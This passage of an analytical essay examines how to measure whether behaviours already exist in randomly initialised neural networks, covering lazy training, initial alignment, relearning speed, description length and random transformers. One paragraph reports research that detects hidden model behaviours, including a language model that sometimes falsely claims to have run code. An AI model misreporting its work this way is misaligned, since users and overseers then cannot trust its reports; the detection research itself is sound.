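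Any wide random network is therefore close to one that gives the correct digit labels, and also to one that labels every 3 as an 8. But Amari's "target function" is only a list of n outputs, so the theorem doesn't cover new inputs, whereas the strong lottery ticket theorem covers every permitted input. The argument also fails once n exceeds roughly √p. For the 60,000 training images of MNIST, it would need a layer of about 3.6 billion neurons.

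Distances can still differ between targets even when all of them are small. Let e be the list of changes we want in the n outputs, and let K be the n × n table whose entry for two examples is the sum, over all hidden neurons, of the product of the neuron's outputs on them. In Amari's simplest case, with only the output weights free to change, the smallest movement that works satisfies

‖Δv‖² = eᵀK⁻¹e.

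Suppose two images are so similar that K/p has 1 on its diagonal and 0.9 elsewhere, and that the network starts with an output of zero on both. To give both images the label +1, the weights must move a distance of 1.03/√p. To give them opposite labels, the weights must move 4.47/√p, more than four times as far. The ratio of two distances can therefore show which labels the network fits more easily, even though both distances shrink to zero as the network grows. But K/p is an average over many random neurons, so in a wide network it is nearly the same for every seed. The ratio is therefore a measure of the architecture and the distribution of the weights, as most of the other measures were.

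### What the tangent space leaves out

Wentworth proposed that training selects a function from the random network's tangent space. On this view, each training example gives one linear equation in the weight changes Δθ. A large network has many more weights than there are training examples, so the equations have many solutions, and gradient descent reaches one of them.

This requires the linear approximation to stay accurate until training stops, which Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, call lazy training. They show that it happens when

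κ = ‖f(θ₀) − y‖ · ‖D²f(θ₀)‖ / ‖Df(θ₀)‖²

is much less than 1, where y is the list of target outputs, and Df and D²f are the first and second derivatives of the network's outputs with respect to its weights. Roughly, the outputs have to reach their targets before the first derivatives have had time to change.

This condition depends on the scale of the output as well as the size of the network. If we multiply the output by a constant α, the second derivative becomes α times as large and the squared first derivative α² times as large. As long as the starting output is close to zero, κ and the movement in the weights then both shrink like 1/α. Multiplying the output by a large enough constant can therefore make almost any network lazy and keep its trained weights as close to the starting weights as we like.

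For a network that adds up the outputs of m hidden neurons and multiplies the sum by α(m), Chizat and colleagues show that κ is on average at most about

1/√m + 1/(m·α(m)).

With α(m) = 1/√m, which matches the table above, κ is about 0.02 for 10,000 neurons (ignoring constants) and falls as the network gets wider. With α(m) = 1/m, the second term is 1 at every width, and individual neurons can move a long way.

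Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, argues that engineers who want a wide network to train well have only one free choice when setting hyperparameters such as the learning rate and the size of the initial weights. That choice determines how much the hidden neurons' outputs change during training. At the lazy end, in a layer of n neurons, each neuron's output changes by about 1/√n of its size, or 1% for 10,000 neurons. In the rich regime, at the other end, the change is comparable to the output's size, and the neurons come to respond to new features of the data.

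Lazy networks can't learn features this way. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) points out that the hidden features of a lazy network with one hidden layer stay random and fixed throughout training. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) shows that this matters when a network must judge whether two symbols are the same. Rich networks learn a general solution, in which a neuron's weights for the two symbols point in the same or opposite directions. Lazy networks can't form this pattern, so they rely on statistical associations and need a lot of training data.

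Chizat and colleagues compared lazy and ordinary training on the colour photographs of CIFAR-10, using widened versions of two standard image networks:

| Network | Ordinary training | Lazy training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-11 | 89.7% | 61.7% |
| ResNet | 91.0% | 56.7% |

The accuracies in the table are for new photographs. The lazy networks got only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training photographs right, although they had more than enough weights to fit them all. So the table partly reflects how slowly gradient descent solves these particular equations, and the tangent space may contain better functions than the ones it found. Chizat and colleagues cite a specially designed linearised network that reached 77.4%. Even so, ordinary training clearly does something that lazy training doesn't, and Lavie, Levi and Kahn agree in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) that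 practical networks often operate far from the lazy limit. Wentworth's candidates therefore describe some very wide networks fairly well, but probably not the ones people use.

### The same function at different distances

Outside the lazy regime, another problem with distance is that weights can be far apart and still compute the same function. A ReLU neuron with incoming and outgoing weights of 1 computes the same function as one with an incoming weight of 10 and an outgoing weight of 0.1, because the larger incoming weight makes the ReLU's output ten times as large and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. The two pairs of weights are about 9 apart, which is more than six times the length of the original pair. More extreme pairs, such as 1,000 and 0.001, can make the distance as large as we like. Reordering the neurons in a layer also moves the weights without changing the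 function.

Step counts have different defects. Doubling the batch size doubles the data behind each step, and doubling the learning rate makes each step longer. Such changes don't multiply every behaviour's step count by the same factor, so the ratio of two behaviours' step counts also depends on the batch size and learning rate.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar whose rules let each symbol expand in several ways. They then continued training on sequences that used only half of the rules. The models soon stopped producing the deleted rules, but kept interpreting them correctly in context for orders of magnitude more steps. When the learning rate tripled, the models stopped producing the deleted rules three times sooner and stopped interpreting them correctly nine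 times sooner.

The optimiser explains this. Luo and colleagues used Adam, a common variant of gradient descent that rescales each update so that a weight moves by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the gradient's size. If the updates to a weight all point the same way, it moves about ηt in t steps, so the number of steps needed to move a given distance is proportional to 1/η. If the updates are mostly noise, they partly cancel and the weight moves only about η√t, so the number of steps is proportional to 1/η². The number of steps taken to lose the first ability scaled as 1/η, and the number taken to lose the second scaled as 1/η². An optimiser that handled noise differently could give different ratios again.

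The weights also kept drifting, at a rate consistent with accumulated noise, long after the models' output had settled. Late in training, distance from the starting weights may therefore mostly reflect how long training has run.

### Comparing outputs, and comparing with a fresh network

The simplest way to repair distance is to compare outputs instead of weights. For two functions f and g, we can use the average squared difference,

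E_x[(f(x) − g(x))²],

over the inputs we care about. Rescaling or reordering neurons doesn't affect it. For an untrained network, though, it gives little information. A random network with ten outputs agrees with the correct digit labels on about 10% of images, and it agrees with almost any other balanced set of labels about as often.

For step counts, we can divide by the number of steps that a fresh random network needs under the same conditions:

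T(θ) / T(θ′),

where θ′ has the same architecture and both networks get the same data, optimiser, learning rate and batch size. A ratio well below 1 means that θ has a head start. The ratio can still depend on the settings, so it is best to check it at more than one learning rate.

Frankle and Carbin's winning ticket trained 2.51 times as fast as the same mask with fresh random weights. This doesn't show that its seed was special, because training from that seed selected the mask. A fair comparison between seeds would give each one a mask from its own training. The ratio of training speeds would then probably be close to 1, since the method finds winning tickets from many seeds.

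### Alignment before the first step

A random network's outputs are far from almost every target, but they may still be slightly correlated with it, and gradient descent can amplify a slight correlation. Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues (2022), in *An initial alignment between neural network and target is needed*, make this precise. For a target f and a neuron whose output on input x is N(x; θ₀), they first calculate the correlation E_x[f(x)·N(x; θ₀)]. They square it, so that positive and negative correlations don't cancel, and average over random draws of the weights. The initial alignment is the largest value for any neuron in the network:

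max over neurons N of E_θ₀[(E_x[f(x)·N(x; θ₀)])²].

Suppose a ReLU neuron has 100 inputs, each +1 or −1 with equal probability, and random weights with variance 1/100. If the target is just the first input, x₁, the alignment is about 0.0025. If the target is the product x₁x₂, the alignment is about 0.000016, roughly 160 times smaller. Each further input in the product divides the alignment by roughly the number of inputs.

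Their theorem concerns a sequence of yes-or-no targets with more and more inputs. The alignment is negligible if, as the number of inputs n grows, it eventually falls faster than 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n. In that case, gradient descent can't learn a padded version of the target, which has extra inputs that don't affect the answer. Even after training, the network's correlation with the target is still negligible. The padding can be fairly modest, for example from 100 inputs to 1,000.

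The result assumes that:

- the inputs are independent and equally likely to be +1 or −1;
- the network is fully connected, and its starting weights are independent draws from one distribution;
- the size of the network and the number of steps grow no faster than some power of n;
- each gradient contains a little random noise and has a maximum size;
- the neurons used to measure alignment have a suitable nonlinear function, which includes the ReLU but excludes polynomials.

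The proof first shows that a negligible alignment means the target depends almost entirely on products of many inputs. A fully connected random network treats its inputs alike, so if it could learn the padded target, it could learn every version with the inputs in a different order. Those versions are nearly uncorrelated, so the gradient is almost the same whichever of them is the real target, and the noise hides the difference.

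The padding is a real limitation. Abbe and colleagues mention an unusual network, with cosine neurons and weights of +1 or −1, that can learn a function whose padded version is hard to learn. They suspect the result extends to other architectures but haven't proved it.

In further experiments with 100 inputs, training did not generalise well on two targets whose alignment was about a twentieth that of a majority vote. For three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, such as cats and dogs, a clear difference in alignment went with a clear difference in the accuracy of a trained convolutional network. Three pairs are too few to show how reliable the relationship is.

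Initial alignment is a good candidate for a measure of presence, because a behaviour can score too low on it and a low score has a proven consequence. It is also less demanding than Wentworth's strictest standard, which required a neuron that already responds to dogs and little else, since a neuron very slightly better than chance may be enough to start training. However, the measure averages over all seeds, so it describes how well an architecture suits a target rather than whether a particular network contains the behaviour. Like the earlier measures, it can't distinguish correct names from swapped ones, since f and −f have the same squared correlation.

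### A race between neurons

The random draw does seem to determine which neurons the trained network relies on. Pinson (2026), in *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race*, followed individual neurons in ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The main experiment used 250 hidden neurons and 200 greyscale CIFAR-10 images, with aeroplanes and cats in one class and cars and birds in the other.

At any moment, gradient descent pulls a neuron's incoming weights towards a target direction. Early in training, this is roughly the sum of the images from one class minus the sum of those from the other, counting only images that activate the neuron. Let δ be the angle between the incoming weights and this direction, and let a be the neuron's size, meaning the length of its incoming weight vector times the length of its outgoing one. Before the loss starts to fall, and once the neuron points roughly the right way,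 Pinson derives

da/dt = λ g cos(δ) a,

where λ is the learning rate and g is the strength of the pull. The size therefore grows exponentially, and faster for neurons with a smaller angle. Suppose two neurons start at the same size and feel the same pull, one with cos(δ) = 0.9 and the other with 0.6. By the time the first has grown a thousandfold, the second has grown only a hundredfold. The large neurons then reduce the loss, which weakens the gradient for all of them, so the small ones rarely catch up.

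In the experiment, a neuron's angle before the first step already predicted much of its final size. By step 500, before the loss dropped, the angle predicted it very well. Pinson shows this in plots but gives no correlation coefficient. The pattern was weaker with starting weights of a more usual size, and the exponential growth was even less distinct with 2,000 images. The starting angle can't predict final size perfectly, because groups of neurons learn at different speeds and the target directions move once the loss begins to fall.

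This supports a modest form of Frankle and Carbin's conjecture that training selects well-initialised weights. The neurons that grew large had a favourable direction from the start, but they weren't yet useful detectors, and we can identify them only by using the labelled images to calculate the target directions. With another seed, other neurons would grow large and the network would presumably learn the task about as well. The seed therefore helps to explain which neurons grew large, but not why the network learned to separate aeroplanes from cars.

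### When large networks settle

In larger networks, the starting weights determine less of the outcome. In 2020 Frankle and three colleagues tested this by training two copies of a network from the same weights but with different random batches. They count the starting point as stable if the loss stays low all along the straight line between the two trained networks, because the choice of batches then doesn't affect which region of weight space training ends up in.

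Small networks for handwritten digits were stable from initialisation. ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, two large networks trained on ImageNet, became stable only after some training. The subnetworks found by the lottery ticket method reached full accuracy only when they were stable in this sense. This explains why, for large networks, resetting the weights to an early point in training worked but resetting them to θ₀ did not. For those networks, a claim that the ticket was present "from the start" leaves out the first part of training, when the data and their order still influenced the result.

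### Relearning speed

Comparing step counts with a control is more informative for trained networks than for random ones, because two networks with different training histories can differ much more than two random networks with different seeds. Psychologists have long used the same idea to detect memories that people can't recall, by checking whether people relearn the material faster than they learn new material.

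Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, tested this on a language model with 1.5 billion weights and several hundred invented facts. (This is not the Zhou of the supermask experiments.) One version of the model learned a fact, while another was trained on the same names and possible answers but never the fact itself. Both then trained on thousands of other facts until the first had partly forgotten the original one. When Zhou taught both versions the fact, the first improved faster, needing about 18% fewer updates than it did for facts with no related earlier training. A third version, which had first learned a wrong answer to the same question, showed no advantage, so practice with the question doesn't explain the result. The advantage remained after Zhou adjusted for what the model had retained.

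*Lost but not erased* (2026) reports a similar effect in speech models that had switched from one language to another. It measures the effect by how many steps the models took to reach 70% accuracy when relearning the first language. Swapping the earliest layers between models narrowed the difference most, which suggests that much of the advantage lay in how those layers process sound.

But the advantage can disappear. Luo and colleagues trained a model on English and French and then on English alone. Well before step 100, it had almost stopped writing French. When they brought French back early on, the model recovered it immediately, but later its ability to relearn French dropped sharply. Two models that write no French can therefore contain very different amounts of it.

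Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use learning speed to look for behaviours that a model shows only in rare situations. They train the model on examples of the suspected behaviour for 100 steps, letting only a random fraction of the trainable weights change, and divide its score by the score it gets when all of those weights can change. The language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes produces false claims that it has run a piece of code. Training 5% of an adapter's weights gave a ratio of 0.64 for that behaviour. The ratio was 0.00 for lashing out at users and for recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that an earlier large search for prompts had failed to trigger.

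This test had no control model, so it couldn't rule out that false reports about code are easier for any model to learn. In another test, which did have controls, Gemma3-27b-it, a model that tends to express distress in long conversations, readily learned to do so with 15 to 25% of the adapter's weights, while two models without that tendency did not. With too few weights, no model learned the behaviour, and with all of them, every model did. If the training is powerful enough to teach a behaviour from nothing, fast learning is not evidence that the behaviour was already present.

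The retraining data can also make the results misleading. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) warns that training on related material can teach supposedly forgotten facts to a model that had never learned them. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) found that retraining restored forgotten facts when the sentences had the same form as the forgotten ones, even if they were about different people, but not when they were about the same people in a different form. A control model therefore needs the same retraining data, down to the wording.

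## Cases in which the measures disagree

Some of the measures set limits on others, but most of these limits work in only one direction, so a behaviour can be close to a random network on one measure and far from it on another.

### What one measure guarantees about another

A high prior guarantees a short description. To describe a behaviour with prior probability P, we can draw random networks from a fixed seed until one shows the behaviour, then write down how many draws it took. This number is about 1/P, so it takes about log₂(1/P) bits. Two of the 512 tiny networks compute XOR, so the first one turns up after about 256 draws, and its position in the sequence takes about 8 bits. Hutter (2007), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, gives the general inequality, which we used earlier for truly random weights. Up to a constant,

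description length ≤ −log₂ P + (length of a program that describes the sampling).

*Minimal Random Code Learning* (2018) uses this idea to compress trained networks. Training produces a distribution Q of good weights, and the sender searches random draws from a fixed distribution for one that resembles a draw from Q. If the KL divergence between the two distributions is C nats (a nat is 1.44 bits), about e^C draws are enough. For 10 nats, that is about 22,000 draws, and the number of the chosen draw takes 14.4 bits. 1,000 nats would require far too many draws, so the method encodes the weights in blocks, according to *Minimal Random Code Learning with Mean-KL Parameterization* (2023).

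A behaviour with a high prior P is also easy to find by random search if we can check each draw quickly, because the search takes about 1/P draws. For a behaviour with a prior of 20 bits, that is about a million draws.

A short, fast program comes with a weaker guarantee. The blind search described earlier finds it in about 2^length times its running time. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* notes that this requires a quick way to verify the answer. Levin (2022) warns in *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* that every bit the programming language wastes doubles the search time. The two lines of Python that create a random network take 480 bits, so a blind search for that script alone would have to cover 2⁴⁸⁰ programs. The guarantee is useful only when we already know all but a few dozen bits of the program.

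If training succeeds with few examples, the behaviour has a short description, because a program can contain the examples and repeat the training. Suppose a network learns to read digits from ten batches of 32 images. At 784 pixels of eight bits each, the images take about 2 million bits. If the program is given the images and has to contain only their labels, it needs about 1,060 bits, plus the training script and the random seed. The length depends on the number of different examples rather than the number of training steps, so fifty passes through the same 320 images add running time but almost no length.

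The converses do not always hold. A short description implies a high prior if we draw random programs, since coin tosses produce any given L-bit program with probability 2⁻ᴸ. But drawing random weights gives a different distribution over functions, and a function that is easy to write in Python may be very rare among random networks.

### A constant function

Always answering "no" is close to a random network's behaviour by almost every measure. A program that does it is a few characters long, a third of the 512 tiny networks compute it, and gradient descent only has to lower the output bias to produce it. If a network answers "no" whenever its output is zero, a mask that deletes every weight also produces it.

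The prior depends on the architecture and the pass mark. *Neural networks are a priori biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (Mingard, Skalse and colleagues, 2019) proves that, for a single neuron with n binary inputs and no bias, the number of input combinations on which it outputs 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 2ⁿ − 1. With 100 inputs, the chance that it never outputs 1 is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, a prior of 100 bits. But the chance that it outputs 1 on at most 1% of input combinations is about 1%, or 6.6 bits. Adding a bias or more ReLU layers makes such lopsided functions more common.

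### Parity of ten inputs out of a hundred

Suppose a function has 100 binary inputs but depends on only ten of them, and outputs 1 when an odd number of those ten are 1. There are C(100, 10), or about 1.7 × 10¹³, ways to choose the ten inputs, so specifying them takes 44 bits. Given that choice, a short script can compute the function. A small network can also compute it, so a large enough random network contains a subnetwork that does, which a mask can select.

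It is also easy to find from labelled examples. Let sᵢ be 1 if input i is relevant and 0 if it isn't. Each example then gives one equation,

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₁₀₀x₁₀₀ = y,

where we count only whether the sum is odd or even. With three inputs, for instance, the examples 110 → 1, 011 → 1 and 111 → 0 give s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1 and s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0. Subtracting the first equation from the last leaves s₃ = 1, so s₂ = 0 and s₁ = 1. With 100 inputs, about 110 random examples almost always determine the answer, and Gaussian elimination, the school method for solving such equations, takes around a million simple operations. A laptop does that in a fraction of a second.

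Gradient descent can't use this method, because it works with averages over examples. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains why averages reveal so little. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, so if we take a quantity that stays between −1 and 1 and square its correlation with each parity, the squares add up to at most 1. At most 1/τ² parities can therefore have a correlation of τ or more with it. If we can measure averages only to within τ, each measurement tests at most 1/τ² of the possible choices. Finding the right one takes T measurements, where

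T/τ² ≥ about 1.7 × 10¹³.

Barak and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, give this bound as n^k, up to a constant factor, for k relevant inputs out of n. They found that ordinary networks learn small parities, with up to 30 inputs and four relevant ones, in a number of steps not far above the bound. Accuracy stays flat for a long time while the relevant weights slowly grow. *Egalitarian Gradient Descent* (2025) trained networks on two relevant inputs out of 400, three out of 100 and four out of 50. Of these, four out of 50 has the most possible sets of relevant inputs, 230,300, while ten out of 100 would have about 75 million times as many.

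The bound alone doesn't make this case impossible. Each training step of a network with a million weights measures a million averages, and batches of 1,000 examples measure each one to within about 0.03, so 17,000 steps would satisfy the bound. But that assumes every weight is used to test different choices as efficiently as possible, and ordinary neurons are much less efficient. In a ReLU neuron with 100 starting weights of equal size, each example contributes 1, −1 or 0 to the gradient of a weight, apart from a common factor. For a relevant weight, the average of these contributions is only about 5 × 10⁻⁸ in size. Reducing the noise to that level takes about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples, or six trillion batches of 32. Specialised hardware might manage this, but no ordinary training run would. With 30 relevant inputs out of 1,000, the description grows only to 191 bits and elimination is still quick.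 But the bound alone makes that case impossible, because T/τ² has to be at least 2 × 10⁵⁷.

The parity is also absent from the tangent space, where Wentworth looked for the functions that training can reach. A network with a billion weights has at most a billion independent derivatives. Since the parities are uncorrelated, weighted sums of these derivatives can reproduce on average at most 10⁹/(1.7 × 10¹³), or 0.006%, of each parity's squared size. So the same random network can contain the parity under a mask but not as a weighted sum of its derivatives, and training has to change what the hidden neurons compute in order to learn it.

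Singh, De Llanza and Buckley (2026), in *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories*, study this gap between representing a function and discovering it. A network that represents a parity of k inputs needs only about k hidden neurons, however many irrelevant inputs there are. To discover the parity, the starting network needs neurons that differ enough for the gradient of at least one to stand out from the noise. Singh and colleagues measure this variety by the effective width R, the number of independent directions needed to reproduce all the neurons' outputs to a given accuracy. For D inputs, N fresh examples and non-negative starting weights, they find that discovery becomes possible at about

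N × R = D^(k−1),

leaving out logarithms and constants that depend on k. Twice as many examples can make up for half the width. Well below this threshold, noise can hide every difference between the parities, and a learner that moves only in response to gradients never starts. So a much larger network than the function needs may still be useful during training.

If 10% of the labels are wrong, elimination fails, because wrong equations spoil the solution. *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025) reports that no known algorithm learns noisy sparse parities in a time that grows much more slowly than n^k. We could still try every choice of ten inputs out of 100, which would take about five hours at a billion choices per second. For gradient descent, the errors shrink the signal by a fifth, so it needs about 1.6 times as many examples.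 The description is still 44 bits. The label errors thus multiply the search time by many thousands but leave the other measures almost unchanged.

### Random labels

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. If we replace each label with a random one, the list of labels takes 50,000 × log₂ 10, or about 166,000 bits, and almost no such list has a noticeably shorter description. By Hutter's inequality, the prior probability of a typical list is therefore at most about 2⁻¹⁶⁶⁰⁰⁰, so guess and check would need to draw at least about 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ random networks to find one that produces it.

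Gradient descent doesn't take much longer to fit random labels than correct ones. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) trained several standard networks on random labels without changing any settings. A small version of the image network Inception, with 1.6 million weights, got every training label right. It classified 9.8% of new photographs correctly, no better than guessing, compared with about 86% after training on the correct labels. Even on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs and 1,000 classes, a larger network fitted 95% of the random labels.

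In a wide network, the weights don't have to move far during training. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Generalization in Deep Networks*, measured the movement in networks with four hidden layers. With both correct and corrupted labels, the total distance from the starting weights stayed about the same or fell as the layers got wider, apart from a slight rise at very large widths. Two layers of H neurons are connected by H² weights, so if the total distance is constant, each weight moves by only about 1/H. Its starting size is about 1/√H, so with 10,000 neurons per layer, the typical change is around 1% of the starting weight.

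Nagarajan and Kolter found that distance from the initial weights grew with the share of wrong labels, especially for large training sets, so this measure puts random labels further away than correct ones. But it still rates them as close to the untrained network, although nobody would say that this network already contained 166,000 random bits chosen after its weights were set.

The labels were in the training data, and gradient descent copied them into the weights. Each example specifies the output for one photograph, so the network can memorise the labels without discovering anything. With the parity, nearly all the labels are just as easy to memorise, but the 44 bits that matter are spread so thinly across the labels that averages barely show those bits.

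### Labels made with a secret key

Suppose we replace the random labels with ones chosen by encrypting each photograph with a standard cipher under a secret 128-bit key and using the result to pick one of the ten classes. Anyone with the key can label any photograph, including new ones, with a program of a few hundred bits, most of which is the script that calls the cipher.

Without the key, these labels look random. Finzi and colleagues make this point about pseudorandom generators. Without the secret seed, no observer with a reasonable amount of computing time can tell a generator's output from true randomness. A good cipher has the same property, so gradient descent will memorise the 50,000 training labels about as easily as before and do no better than guessing on new photographs. If training went noticeably better or worse than on random labels, it would be a quick way to tell the cipher's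 labels from random ones, and the cipher would be broken.

A short program does exist, and exhaustive search would eventually find it. We could recognise it quickly, since about 40 labels are enough to rule out nearly every wrong key. But there are 3.4 × 10³⁸ keys, so a computer that tried a billion billion of them per second would need about ten trillion years. The parity also has a short description, but it has only 44 unknown bits, which can be searched in an afternoon.

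This case also shows that a measured description length can be far too high. Someone who doesn't know the key would fail to compress the training labels and report about 166,000 bits, the same as for truly random labels, when the true figure is several hundred times smaller.

### The cases side by side

The last case is the earlier ten-layer target with 361,000 weights. On the optimistic estimate, nearly every random network with two billion weights contains a close copy of it. Writing out the target's weights at the precision the proof requires takes about 9.4 million bits, though a coarser version might be accurate enough.

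| Case | Description | Prior | Best known search | Gradient descent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always "no" | under 100 bits | 1.6 bits in the tiny network | a few draws | a few steps |
| Parity of 10 inputs out of 100 | 44 bits and a script | at least 44 bits | under a second | about 2 × 10¹⁴ examples |
| Random labels for 50,000 photographs | 166,000 bits | at least about 166,000 bits | one training run | one training run, with little movement per weight |
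| Labels made with a 128-bit key | 128 bits and a script | at least 128 bits | up to 2¹²⁸ keys | memorises the training labels, but only guesses on new photographs |
| Typical network with 361,000 weights | up to 9.4 million bits | unknown, but tiny | minutes with the target, no guarantee without it | no guarantee |

Counting gives upper bounds on the minimum priors for the parity and the key. A fully connected random network is statistically symmetric in its inputs, so all 1.7 × 10¹³ parities are equally likely and each has a probability of at most one in 1.7 × 10¹³. The true figure must be much smaller, because the output also has to be independent of the other 90 inputs. The 2¹²⁸ keys give different functions, so their average probability is at most 2⁻¹²⁸.

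The table omits two measures. The first, the corrected mask length, behaves like the prior in the table on average over random networks. The second, the number of bits that a seeded random network saves, is at most a few hundred in every row.

### One right measure or several

Conditional description length is the strongest candidate for a single correct measure. Most of the guarantees at the start of this section show that the description length is short, because a high prior or a small set of training examples each provides a short program. On this view, the other measures give upper bounds on description length, and they disagree because some of the bounds are loose.

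Vergara-Browne and colleagues make this case for trained language models. Researchers had argued that adapting a model adds little to it because it takes only a few examples, changes to a few weights, or a prompt alone. Program length measures the examples, weight changes and prompts in the same unit. In the experiments, prompts gave the best short programs, training examples the best medium-length ones and adapters the best long ones. The common unit also shows that a change that is small per weight can be large in total. Other researchers had compressed the changes made by fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For a model with three billion weights, that is about three billion bits, while the whole training set for school maths takes only about 30 million.

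The table supports this view on the question of where a behaviour came from. For the random labels, description length correctly implies that 166,000 bits had to come from the data, whereas gradient distance suggests that they were almost present in the network already. For the parity, a defender of this view also seems right to say that the 2 × 10¹⁴ examples show a weakness of gradient descent and are not evidence of what the network contained.

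But description length is a poor guide to what training will do. By this measure, the parity is thousands of times closer than the random labels, yet an ordinary training run fits the labels and doesn't find the parity. The measure also doesn't show what an outsider could find, because it is the minimum over all programs, including those that contain the secret key.

Levin's combined measure, which adds the logarithm of the running time to program length, fixes only part of this. If a program may read the labelled examples, it can solve the parity by elimination, which adds about 20 bits for running time. The labels made with the key require about 128 bits, whether the program contains the key or searches for it. This agrees with the search column. But the measure still rates the parity as easy, because it considers the best possible algorithm rather than gradient descent, which engineers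 use to train networks.

The alternative is to accept that these methods measure different things. The saving in description length concerns what the network stored, and the prior concerns what chance would produce. The amount of search needed limits what an adversary could find, and gradient distance limits what a trainer would reach. The danger is that claims of pre-existence become too easy to defend, because someone can pick whichever measure makes a behaviour look present. For example, they could claim that a wide network already contained a fit to random labels by pointing to how little its weights moved.

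Judging from the table, testing two claims separately could prevent this. The claim that a network already contained a behaviour is about information, so it should be judged by how much the network shortens the behaviour's description. Random networks fail this test in every row. The claim that training would easily have produced the behaviour is a prediction about a particular algorithm, so it should be judged by how many gradient steps or examples the behaviour needs compared with a rival behaviour. The random labels pass the second test but fail the first, so evidence for one claim can't replace evidence for the other.

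## What published claims say once a measure is supplied

Few published pre-existence claims make clear whether they are about the information in a network or about what training will do to it. Many also leave out what we would have to do to the network to see the behaviour. A complete claim names:

- the behaviour and a pass mark, such as 90% of unseen sums correct;
- the network and the permitted intervention, such as a mask, a new input layer, a prompt or a constant added to its internal state;
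- the measure, such as bits, prior probability, search time or training steps;
- the baseline, meaning the value of the same measure for fresh random networks and for other behaviours of similar complexity.

The intervention needs the most care because it can supply the behaviour itself. If we can retrain every weight, a network "contains" any behaviour it can learn. For the baseline, we compare the network with freshly initialised networks and the behaviour with rival behaviours, to see whether each is special.

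### Random transformers that can add

Zhong and Andreas (2024), in *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, tested whether transformers have some algorithmic abilities before training. They trained only the embedding and unembedding of a two-layer transformer and froze the random weights between them. The embedding gives each token (a number, digit or symbol) and each position in the sequence its own list of 1,024 numbers. The unembedding turns the final internal state into a score for every possible next token.

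One task was to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 199. Another showed up to 30 pairs of markers and values, then repeated one marker and asked for its value. The others were adding ten-digit numbers and judging whether a string of up to 60 brackets was balanced. Accuracy on test inputs, as the median of ten random starts, was:

| Task | Random middle, width 1,024 | Random middle, width 16 | Fully trained, width 16 | Numbers trained at the ends, width 1,024 |
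| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Addition with remainder | 100% | 1.3% | 97.2% | 203,776 |
| Finding a marked value | 100% | 7.5% | 12.0% | 626,688 |
| Ten-digit addition | 100% | 26.6% | 67.5% | 104,448 |
| Balanced brackets | 100% | 87.3% | 100% | 90,112 |

The frozen middle has 25.2 million weights, so the trained ends are at most 2.4% of the wide network. (The count for addition with remainder fits a divisor of 97. With 199, the ends would have about 413,000 numbers.)

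Zhong and Andreas conclude that the random network can already perform these tasks, once we find the right way to encode the inputs and outputs. A good argument for this is that the embedding handles each token separately, so it can't add two numbers. Without the middle layers, the output would depend only on the last number, and the network could do no better than guess. The encoding is therefore too weak to solve the problem alone, as Aaronson's test for the waterfall requires. The alignment maps that matched untrained Pythia models to an algorithm were much more powerful than this encoding.

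But the trained embedding and unembedding still supply much of the solution. In addition with remainder, the trained embeddings arranged the numbers in circles. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and the sum accounts for the remainder because angles wrap around. The embedding therefore contributes the main idea of the solution, and the frozen layers combine the angles. When Zhong and Andreas trained only the unembedding and left the embedding random, the network got 47.9% of the training sums right but only 0.4% of the test sums, about the same as guessing. On the task of finding a marked value, it was right 17.7% of the time. So these abilities are mostly not present in a weighted combination of the random network's outputs, which is where Demski suggested a dog detector might be.

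Training the embedding concentrates the computation in a few directions that run across many neurons. For modular addition, the ten most important directions in the embeddings accounted for 73% of the variation, while the ten most variable neurons accounted for only 3%. Every random weight stays in use, so the behaviour is present in a different sense than when a mask selects some of the weights.

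Measured by description length, the random network contributes almost nothing. A Python function for addition with remainder, `lambda a,b:(a+b)%199`, takes 20 characters, or 160 bits, so no network could shorten the description by more than that. The trained ends contain hundreds of thousands of numbers. Zhong and Andreas measured how much arbitrary information such ends can store by training a narrower network to memorise random associations. It stored 0.41 bits per trained number, compared with 2.88 when they trained all the weights. At 0.41 bits per number, even the ends of the bracket network could hold about 37,000 bits, far more than a program for checking brackets needs.

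The wide networks succeeded consistently across ten random initialisations, so their success did not depend on a particular draw. For rival behaviours, the most useful comparison is an experiment in which Zhong and Andreas trained the input and output layers of one random transformer to imitate another. This worked well for narrow targets, but the error rose sharply as the target's width increased from 12 to 16 and then to 32. The arithmetic and bracket tasks also need few dimensions (six are enough for modular addition). A wide random transformer therefore seems able to perform many low-dimensional computations, including arbitrary ones that nobody would call algorithms.

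The full claim is that nearly every random two-layer transformer of width 1,024 can perform these four tasks perfectly or almost perfectly if we train its embedding and unembedding. This doesn't show that random weights are especially suited to addition, or that a network would learn it quickly in training. For three of the tasks, training ran for 10,000 steps, with 1,000 new examples per step. The reported scores are from the end of training, so they don't show whether the random layers made learning faster.

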